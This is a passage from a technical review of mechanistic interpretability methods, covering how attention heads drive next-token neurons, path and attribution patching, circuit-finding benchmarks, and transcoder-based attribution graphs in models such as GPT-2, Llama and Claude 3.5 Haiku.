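The explanation score is the average of two fractions. The first is the fraction of prompts GPT-4 labelled active on which the head was active, and the second is the fraction of prompts it labelled inactive on which the head was inactive. Neo and colleagues call these the true positive and true negative rates, but their formula calculates precision and negative predictive value. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. In GPT-2 Large, the mean score was 0.571 with 10 prompts per explanation, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30.

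On ten evenly divided prompts, a score of 0.575 is less than one more correct prediction than guessing would give. When GPT-4 gave all ten prompts the same label, only one of the two fractions could be computed, and that fraction was used as the score. A useless explanation could therefore score 0.7 if the head was active on seven of the ten prompts.

Some heads could still have good explanations even though the average is near chance, and Neo and colleagues report several with high scores. But with only ten prompts, random guessing would get at least nine right about once in a hundred attempts, so a search over many heads will turn up some high scores by luck. Better evidence comes from repeating the procedure with random neurons from the same layers, which gave a less favourable distribution of scores. Scores in smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models were also better than the random baseline.

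The average may also understate how consistent the heads are. Some were active when a phrase from earlier in the prompt was about to repeat, as an induction head would be. GPT-4 missed the repetition and gave explanations such as "a more complex context or multiple ideas", so these heads scored low. A current model might do better.

To test whether the heads mattered for the prediction, Neo and colleagues set each head's output to zero in turn and recorded how much the probability of the neuron's token fell. It fell more on prompts where the head was active, and the difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 sizes, with p-values from 10⁻⁵ in the smallest to 10⁻²³ in the largest. But the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. This may be because other heads respond to the same phrases, or because later components compensate for the missing head, as the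 backup name movers do in the IOI circuit.

This ablation supports the claim that the heads help predict the token. It gives weaker support for the claim that they do so through the neuron, because setting a head to zero removes its contribution to every later component and to the logits, and the test did not isolate the effect through the neuron. Together, the results make a reasonable case that some heads drive next-token neurons in particular contexts. They do not show that GPT-2 usually predicts such words this way, or that any one of these heads contributes much.

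### Heads in the same layer

For both GPT-2 and Pythia, Neo and colleagues' formula counts every head up to and including the neuron's own layer. This is correct for GPT-2, but Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so a neuron doesn't receive the output of heads in its own block. For the neurons they studied in Pythia-160M, these heads make up between a twelfth and a tenth of the heads counted. Such a head can get a high score without directly affecting the neuron, and its score also changes the mean and standard deviation that set the threshold.

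The published examples appear unaffected. The paper numbers the heads consecutively through the model, and by that numbering all eight Pythia examples pair a neuron with a head from an earlier layer. Two of those heads are in the first layer, nine or ten layers before their neurons. The average scores for Pythia could still include impossible pairs, but repeating the analysis without them would be easy.

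### Larger models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the same question in models with billions of parameters. *ADAG* (2026), from the same group as Arora and colleagues, measured how far back in the text you have to look to explain why a neuron fired. It tested 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the passages that activated them most. The eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. Only attention moves information between positions, so neurons in later layers must depend on heads that bring it from further away, either directly or through other components.

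In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) narrowed down which neurons are worth tracing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated neurons. Ablating the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range. Neo and colleagues listed their focus on strongly activating prompts as a limitation, but if GPT-2's neurons behave like Qwen's, those prompts are the cases that matter most. In a gated model, one would also have to include strongly negative activations.

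Arora and colleagues trace whole circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and find that about 200 neurons are enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. They hold the attention patterns fixed and draw connections from neuron to neuron. When attention heads carry one neuron's output to a neuron at another position, the graph shows a single connection that sums the contributions of all those heads. This makes the graph much smaller, but it doesn't show which heads were responsible. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out any influence on where the heads attended.

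Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, first select the attention heads that matter most for a task and then find the neurons those heads drive. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which take both images and text, on four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it, and matching it to a description. To select heads, they replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and kept the heads whose replacement hurt performance most. They then replaced the selected heads one at a time and measured how much each neuron's contribution to the right answer fell. A neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its output weights with the vector for the answer. Neurons with the largest drops ranked highest, and drops caused by more important heads counted more. Suppressing the top-ranked neurons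 damaged performance more than suppressing neurons chosen by earlier methods, in both models and on all four tasks.

Running the model again avoids several problems with shares. The normalisation scale adjusts, and any change to a neuron's gate or value shows up in its activation. One extra run per head and example covers all the neurons, so the method is practical for a model with 7 billion parameters.

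It also measures how much a neuron's contribution falls when a head's output is replaced, which is different from a share. The fall may occur because the neuron takes input directly from the head, or from another component that does. The ranking ignores neurons whose contribution rises, so it misses those the head was suppressing. The replacement, an average of the other heads' outputs on the same prompt, still contains information about that prompt and may be a vector that the replaced head would never produce. The method can therefore find neurons that depend on a head, but establishing the route between them takes a more selective intervention.

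## Testing a route by intervention and estimating it by gradients

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's total effect. This combines a direct effect, which reaches the logits through the residual stream alone, with indirect effects, which pass through at least one later head or MLP layer. In the IOI circuit, the previous token heads matter mainly because induction heads use their output. Activation patching can show that a previous token head matters, but not which later component used its output.

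### From one head to one MLP layer

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used throughout their work on IOI, isolates a single connection. To test whether a head affects the answer through one particular later MLP layer, a researcher runs the model four times:

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head and MLP layer.
2. Run the comparison prompt and save the output of the head under test.
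3. Run the original prompt with that head's output from step 2. Hold all other heads and all earlier MLP layers at their values from step 1. Save what the chosen MLP layer now outputs.
4. Run the original prompt with the head back at its original value and the MLP layer's output from step 3. Let everything after that layer run normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Step 3 changes only one term in the residual stream, so the run can be replaced by subtracting the head's original output from the MLP layer's input, adding the comparison output, and normalising the result. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLP layers in this step, but doing so here would mix the direct connection with indirect paths through earlier MLP layers.

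To test a single neuron, one changes only that neuron's activation in step 4. This test would show whether the heads that Neo and colleagues studied act through their next-token neurons.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They write the model so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a model with two layers f₀ and f₁, this gives

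output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The routes in the hypothesis receive the original prompt, and all other routes receive the comparison prompt. If the hypothesis is complete, the output stays the same.

Researchers tested the standard account of induction heads, in which only the key depends on an earlier head, on a two-layer model without MLP layers. The routes in that account explained only 28 percent of what the model's two induction heads contributed, on a scale where 0 percent is as inaccurate as ignoring the heads. Some of the rest came from first-layer heads that attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the current token. Adding those routes, while limiting the key to the token just before, raised the figure to 49 percent. The account of the key improved least, from 53 to 56 percent, which suggests that the key also uses tokens further back. Even a two-layer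 model therefore uses many more routes than the standard account describes.

### Why researchers automated the search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections between its embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and logits, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Of these, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. Only 936 run from a head to an MLP layer, but splitting the MLP layers into neurons turns those 936 into about 2.9 million. Testing each connection by intervention takes at least one run of the model for each pair of prompts. Treating each token position separately adds many more candidates. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

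Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The algorithm starts with all connections and works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on each connection with its value on the comparison prompt, and removes the connection for good if

D(full model, circuit without the connection) − D(full model, circuit) < τ

where D measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, usually by KL divergence, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A lower threshold leaves a larger circuit. The search takes about one forward pass per connection, or tens of thousands for GPT-2 small.

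ACDC can discard a useful connection when another one does the same job. If either is enough, removing the first one tested doesn't change the predictions, so the algorithm discards it. Removing the second then does change them, so the algorithm keeps it. Which one ends up in the circuit depends only on the order of testing. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit show that models contain this kind of redundancy.

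### Replacing many runs with one gradient

A gradient gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as each internal value changes, and a single backward pass through the model computes it for all values at once. Attribution patching, proposed by Neel Nanda, uses these rates to estimate the result of activation patching. Write a for a component's output on the original prompt, a′ for its output on the comparison prompt, and m for the logit difference:

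credit of a = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy, does the same for connections. For a connection from component i to component j, it uses the gradient at j's input, h_j:

credit of i → j = (a_i − a_i′) · ∂m/∂h_j

The estimate is exact only if m changes at a constant rate between the two values. For example, let m be the activation of the ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 2, 0), and suppose that head A writes nothing on the comparison prompt. The neuron is active on the original prompt, so each unit of input adds one unit of activation, and the gradient estimate of head A's contribution is 2. Removing head A lowers the activation by only 1.5, because the activation reaches zero partway and can't fall further. If we take the gradient with head A already removed, the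 neuron is inactive and the estimate is 0.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along the path from a′ to a:

credit of a = (a − a′) · ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂a at a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, head A's output grows from zero to its full size and the neuron's input rises from −0.5 to 1.5. The neuron is inactive for the first quarter of this range and active for the rest. The average gradient is therefore 0.75 times the gradient when the neuron is active, and the credit is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which equals the effect of removing the head. In practice, researchers average the gradient over a few points. With α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the neuron is active at four of the five points, so the estimated credit is 1.6.

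EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues (2024), applies this idea to connections. It moves the prompt's embeddings e in Z steps from the comparison prompt to the original, and averages the gradients:

credit of i → j = (a_i − a_i′) · (1/Z) Σ_k (∂m/∂h_j at e′ + (k/Z)(e − e′))

This takes about Z times as much compute as EAP. All components now change together, which affects the credits. Suppose the outputs of heads A and B both grow evenly from zero. The neuron's input rises from −2.5 to 1.5 and is positive for only the last 37.5 percent of the way, so each head gets a credit of 0.75. The two credits add up to 1.5, which is the effect of removing both heads. Scaling each head alone would give each a credit of 1.5.

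In a real model, a head's output may change unevenly as the embeddings move along the interpolation path. Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG averages the gradients before multiplying by the total change, which gives the wrong weight to stretches where the output changes quickly or slowly. The path also passes through blends of two tokens' embeddings, which the model doesn't normally receive as input. A variant that interpolates activations instead of embeddings has to treat each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

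### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The softmax in an attention head causes the same kind of error as the ReLU. When a head chooses between two positions and one score exceeds the other by 8, the higher-scoring position gets a weight of 0.9997, and small changes to the score barely affect it. If the query from the comparison prompt makes the two scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0027, nearly 190 times too small. As with the ReLU, the error arises because the rate at one end of the path differs from the rate along the rest of it, although here the gradient underestimates the effect instead of overestimating it. Attribution patching can therefore miss components that act through a later head's query or key, such as the S-inhibition heads.

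Kramár and colleagues correct this in AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching. For a query at position i, they combine the comparison query with the original keys, compute the resulting attention weights A′_ij exactly, and use the gradient only for what comes after:

credit of the query = Σ_j (A_ij − A′_ij) · ∂m/∂A_ij

A similar correction applies to keys, and correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. On Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, this correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

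AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 percent, the estimated total is 0.0025, and the component looks 20 times less important than it is. AtP* runs an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. This prevents many cancellations, but the estimates can still miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend running activation patching on the highest-ranked components and then on random groups of the rest, which gives a statistical upper bound on the effect of any component missed.

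Recomputing the softmax doesn't help when several positions hold the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a head with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering either of the first two scores moves weight to the other position, and the output stays at 1. Both the gradient and the true effect of patching one score are therefore zero, and the output changes only when both scores are lowered. They found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that positions with different values also affect the gradient.

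GIM also corrects a double count that occurs when both factors of a product depend on the same input. If a query is 4x, a key is 5x and x is 3, their product is 180. Setting x to zero lowers it by 180, but x times the gradient is 360, because the gradient includes the full effect through both the query and the key. GIM divides the gradient by two at each such product.

### Relevance patching

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a model's output back through its layers so that the total credit stays the same. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use these rules:

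| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the scale σ as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention pattern as a constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant |
| Gated MLP | Halve the gradient at the product of gate and value |

RelP's rule for GELU can reverse the sign of the credit that the gradient gives. At an input of −1, GELU outputs −0.16 and its slope is −0.08, so raising the input slightly would lower the output. Instead of the slope, RelP uses the ratio of output to input, 0.16, and multiplying this by the input gives the actual output. For a ReLU neuron the ratio and the slope are the same, so RelP also credits head A with 2 in the running example.

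This method takes as much compute as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for the new method. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. One likely reason is that the new method holds the attention pattern constant, which leaves out every effect through queries and keys, such as the effect of a previous token head on an induction head.

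Arora and colleagues used RelP to score connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Blocking the gradient through the MLP layers between two neurons limits the score to the direct effect, which still includes paths through the attention heads that carry it between positions. Letting the gradient through those MLP layers gives the total effect. Direct effects produced better circuits, which recovered over 80 percent of the model's performance on verb agreement with about 100,000 connections.

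### Multiplying attention and MLP contributions

If attention and MLP contributions could simply be multiplied, a researcher could trace each half of a layer separately and combine the results. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, tested this with layer-wise integrated gradients on BERT-base, a 12-layer model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. For each output token j of a layer, they measured how much each input token i contributes to each head's output, and how much each head contributes to the layer's output after the MLP. They then compared the combined result with a direct measurement across the whole layer:

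contribution of i to j ≈ Σ_h (contribution of i to head h) × (contribution of head h to j)

Both sides sum to 1 over the input tokens. The smallest average distance between them over 1,700 sentences was 0.214, about the distance produced by moving 15 percent of the total contribution from one token to another. For this result, the integration started with every input token set to the vector of token j. When both attention and the whole layer started from zero vectors, the distance was 0.777.

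These distances are not directly comparable, because the starting point also changes the contributions being predicted. Starting from zero also adds a route that the product omits, because the whole-layer measurement then includes token j's own vector growing from zero in the residual stream, while the product's MLP step holds that vector fixed. Suzuki and colleagues did not compare their distances with distances for random contributions, so it is hard to tell how good 0.214 is. The contributions also measure only how far a vector moves, so two tokens that push it in different directions can get the same value. The multiplication seems to be a rough approximation that depends heavily on the starting point.

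### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, tests circuit-finding methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks the connections. The benchmark then builds circuits from the top 0.1 percent up to all of them, gives the remaining connections their values from a comparison prompt, and computes

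faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where the empty circuit has every connection ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference, which does not by itself prove that the explanation is right. CMD is the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. CPR is the average faithfulness itself, so higher is better.

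| Method | Average CMD, Llama 3.1 8B | Average CPR, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.45 | not given |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating embeddings | 0.10 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| RelP | 0.08 | not given |
| GIM | not given | 2.13 |

The CMD averages come from Arora and colleagues, who added RelP to the original results, and the CPR averages come from Edin and colleagues, who added GIM. On Llama, plain EAP does as well as RelP by CMD and slightly better than EAP-IG, which takes more compute. EAP-IG helps more in smaller models. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, for example, interpolating embeddings lowered CMD from 0.15 to 0.02. Selecting whole components does badly partly because including a component also includes all its outgoing connections.

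GIM led in CPR, but a circuit can score high on CPR without reproducing the model's behaviour. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, GIM's CPR was 3.54, so its circuits averaged more than three times the full model's logit difference. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers. Such a circuit is still useful for finding what supports an answer. By CMD, GIM was about level with EAP-IG.

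Exact patching of every connection did not always give the best results either. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. Exact patching scored 28 percent, worse than a random ranking, while EAP scored 73 percent and EAP-IG with interpolated activations scored 81 percent. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of its low score. It also tests each connection alone, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination.

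However, a researcher studying a single route often wants to know the effect of changing that route alone. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates with activation patching of individual components across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, attribution patching was off by 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one head ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, as one might expect, since it is designed to estimate joint effects.

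Zhang and Wang improve the estimate by adding a term for curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes:

corrected effect = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. The correction roughly doubles the number of backward passes. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a single step of the correction cut the error from 18 to 12 percent, and splitting the change into five steps cut it to 3 percent. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the changes were too large for the approximation, a single step raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. On factual recall, errors of 32 to 64 percent remained even with five steps. The correction also assumes that the model is smooth. A ReLU has no curvature on either side of zero, so a single step would still credit head A with 2.

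The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the usual practice as ranking connections by a gradient-based score and then confirming the top ones by intervention. GPT-2 small has only 936 routes from heads to whole MLP layers, so a researcher could skip the ranking and test them all directly.

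## Tracing routes through learned features

Testing a route from a head to an MLP layer can show that the layer used the head's output, but not which property of the text it responded to. Neurons are finer units, but a polysemantic neuron leaves the same question open. Many researchers therefore trace learned features. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions:

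f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec f + b

Each entry of f is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a small fraction of the features are active on any token.

Marks and colleagues used SAE features as the nodes of sparse feature circuits. Their procedure, which Arora and colleagues describe and reuse, takes pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". It uses integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the choice of verb, then keeps the features with the largest effects. The part of an activation that the SAE fails to reproduce becomes an extra node called an error node. This procedure finds the features that matter for an answer, but explaining how one feature produces another is harder when an MLP layer lies between them.

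### Replacing the MLP layer

An SAE feature before an MLP layer is a direction in the residual stream, and most neurons' input weights have a small component along it. When active, the feature therefore shifts the inputs of thousands of neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinearity to its input, and a feature after the layer depends on a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

Suppose there are only two ReLU neurons. The first feature adds 1 to each neuron's input, and the second feature weights the first neuron's activation by 2 and the second neuron's by −1. If both neurons are already active, the first feature raises the second feature by 1. If only the first neuron is active, and the second is too far below its threshold to be activated by the added input, the effect is 2. If only the second neuron is active, and the first stays inactive, the effect is −1. A gradient gives the correct effect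 for each prompt, but the effect may be different on the next prompt.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that this feature activates another feature after the MLP layer. It would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes fires without activating it. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general result, but doesn't show how strong the connection is on any particular prompt.

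They avoid the problem with a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the MLP layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

An SAE reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream. These correspond to a neuron's input and output weights, but there are many more features than neurons, and few features fire at once. The MLP's nonlinearity is now inside each feature, so the path from one feature's decoder to a later feature's encoder passes only through the stream, the attention heads and the normalisation. These are all linear once the attention weights and the normalisation scale are fixed.

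Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to understand as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

### One feature's contribution through one head

Take a source feature s that is active at "Whitfield", and a target feature t in a later layer at the second "Nora". The contribution of s to t through one head follows in three steps:

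1. The source feature adds a_s d_s to the stream at "Whitfield", where a_s is its activation and d_s its decoder vector.
2. The head attends from position i ("Nora") to position j ("Whitfield") with weight A_ij, so it writes A_ij W_O W_V a_s d_s at "Nora".
3. The target feature takes the dot product of this vector with its encoder vector e_t.

contribution = a_s × A_ij × (e_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s)

In a stream with two dimensions, let the decoder and encoder vectors both be (1, 2), and let the head's OV matrix W_O W_V turn any vector (p, q) into (q, 0.5p). The head turns the decoder vector into (2, 0.5), whose dot product with the encoder vector is 3. If the source activation is 2 and the attention weight is 0.6, the contribution is 2 × 0.6 × 3 = 3.6. On a prompt where the head gives "Whitfield" a weight of only 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.6. Apart from the normalisation scales, the factor of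 3 depends only on the learned weights, so it is the same for both prompts.

The calculation also works backwards. Multiplying the encoder vector by the transposed OV matrix gives (1, 1), the direction at "Whitfield" to which the target feature responds through this head. Its dot product with the source's decoder vector (1, 2) is again 3. A researcher can compute this direction once, then compare it with every feature active at "Whitfield" to see which ones the head passes on to the target.

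To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, compute the contributions of earlier features and heads, keep the largest, and repeat for each of those. Their graphs include attention heads as nodes, so they show which head carried the information.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended this approach to whole prompts in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt, which shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

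They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature is computed from the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

predicted output of MLP layer ℓ = Σ (decoder from layer k to layer ℓ) × (features of layer k), summed over k ≤ ℓ

This is useful when several layers strengthen the same information, because one feature can represent the whole sequence. However, a CLT is larger than a set of per-layer transcoders. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a CLT needs 153 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders need 17 in total.

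Replacing all the model's MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for their largest CLTs:

| Measure | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same top token as the original model | 50% | not given |

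The 50 percent figure covers only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. Even so, a model that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original, and reconstruction errors accumulate from layer to layer.

For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model, which uses the attention patterns and normalisation scales recorded from the original model on that prompt. At every layer and position it also adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. These corrections make its activations and logits match the original model's exactly, so the match doesn't show that the features explain the computation. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

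The graph's other nodes are the active features, the token embeddings and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge = a_s × w(s → t)

where w(s → t) sums over every linear path between them, directly along the stream or through one or more heads, from every layer where s writes before t reads. A feature's input before its threshold is then the sum of its incoming edges. If that input is 4.0, with 2.6 from other features, 0.4 from embeddings and 1.0 from error nodes, a quarter of it remains unexplained.

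Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues next prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges entering each node to sum to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply these numbers along each path from the node to the output and add the results. If feature B supplies 0.6 of an output's input and feature A supplies 0.5 of B's, then A has an influence of 0.3 through B. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes. They then group similar features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

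In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and these activate features that promote "DAG". The connections from the word features to the letter features run through attention heads.

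To test such a graph, the researchers change features in the original model, usually by setting every feature in a group to the negative of its normal value, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Suppressing the features for each of the three words also suppressed the matching letter features. More generally, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second. One layer after a change, its effects in the local replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

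A steering test that succeeds at one chosen strength is weak evidence that a direction has only the meaning its label suggests. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which makes their tests more likely to succeed.

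### What frozen attention leaves out

When attention patterns and normalisation scales are frozen, the edges into a feature add up exactly, so nothing is counted twice and the order of removal doesn't matter. But as in the neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues, an edge from "Whitfield" to "Nora" combines contributions from all the heads that carried it. To find which head mattered, one must split the edge further using the formula for a single head. This is straightforward for routes through one head, but a route through two heads in succession has a separate term for every pair of heads.

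The larger omission is that the graphs don't show why a head attended where it did. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally". The graph for this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows edges from features at "Sally" to the output "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, which is that the head attended there because the preceding word was also "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after the letter B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The acronym graph may have a similar gap, since "National" has almost no influence in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly on attention patterns.

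Their steering tests also keep the attention patterns fixed, so the tests cannot detect these effects either. QK attributions, a later extension of the method, trace attention scores to pairs of features.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal to their origin. The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, a suppressed feature for declining to answer appears only if the researcher already suspects it and adds it.

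### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

A CLT can also give an explanation with fewer steps than the model takes. Suppose that layer 1 computes B from A, and layer 2 computes C from B. A CLT feature that detects A can write B to the output of layer 1 and C to the output of layer 2. Both outputs are correct, but the graph shows A leading directly to C, bypassing B.

The training objective favours this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by an increasing function of its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing a second such vector to another layer raises the concatenated length from 1 to only √2, or 1.41, whereas two separate features with one vector each have a combined length of 2. The function also levels off, so for a strongly active feature the second vector adds almost nothing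 to the penalty.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small model whose computation is known in advance. The model's first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. The CLT's first-layer features responded to combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table.

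Evidence from real language models is less clear. For example, Gemma-2-2B can continue the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders attributed this partly to general features for lists of present-tense verbs, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) attributed it mostly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true circuit, so either account could be wrong.

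Ameisen and colleagues had described this trade-off themselves. For an analogy ending in "Copenhagen", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features in layer 1. They argue that this merging makes a graph easier to read and reduces the chance that one missing feature in a long chain breaks the trace. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph did not show. They acknowledge that if these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful, and they rely on interventions in the original model to catch such errors.

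Other groups have since replicated the method and reproduced many of the original findings in smaller open models, according to a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The comparison used the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. A high score doesn't rule out skipped steps, and skipping steps may even raise the score, because a shorter path has fewer places for errors to enter.

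The replications also show that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better trace. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear connection from the layer's input to its output. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error but did not generally improve the replacement score. Fine-tuning the transcoders to match the original model's predictions made the match closer, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

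Researchers can compare the two kinds of transcoder with circuit-tracer, an open library that works with Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model. EleutherAI has released a separate library, Attribute, and the website Neuronpedia generates graphs without local set-up. If an intermediate step appears only in the per-layer graph, ablating that step in the original model is a more direct test than comparing scores. Agreement between the two graphs does not prove that they show the model's actual mechanism, because an ordinary transcoder can also imitate a layer by a different mechanism. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructs examples of this with a model that computes absolute values.

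### Neurons or learned features

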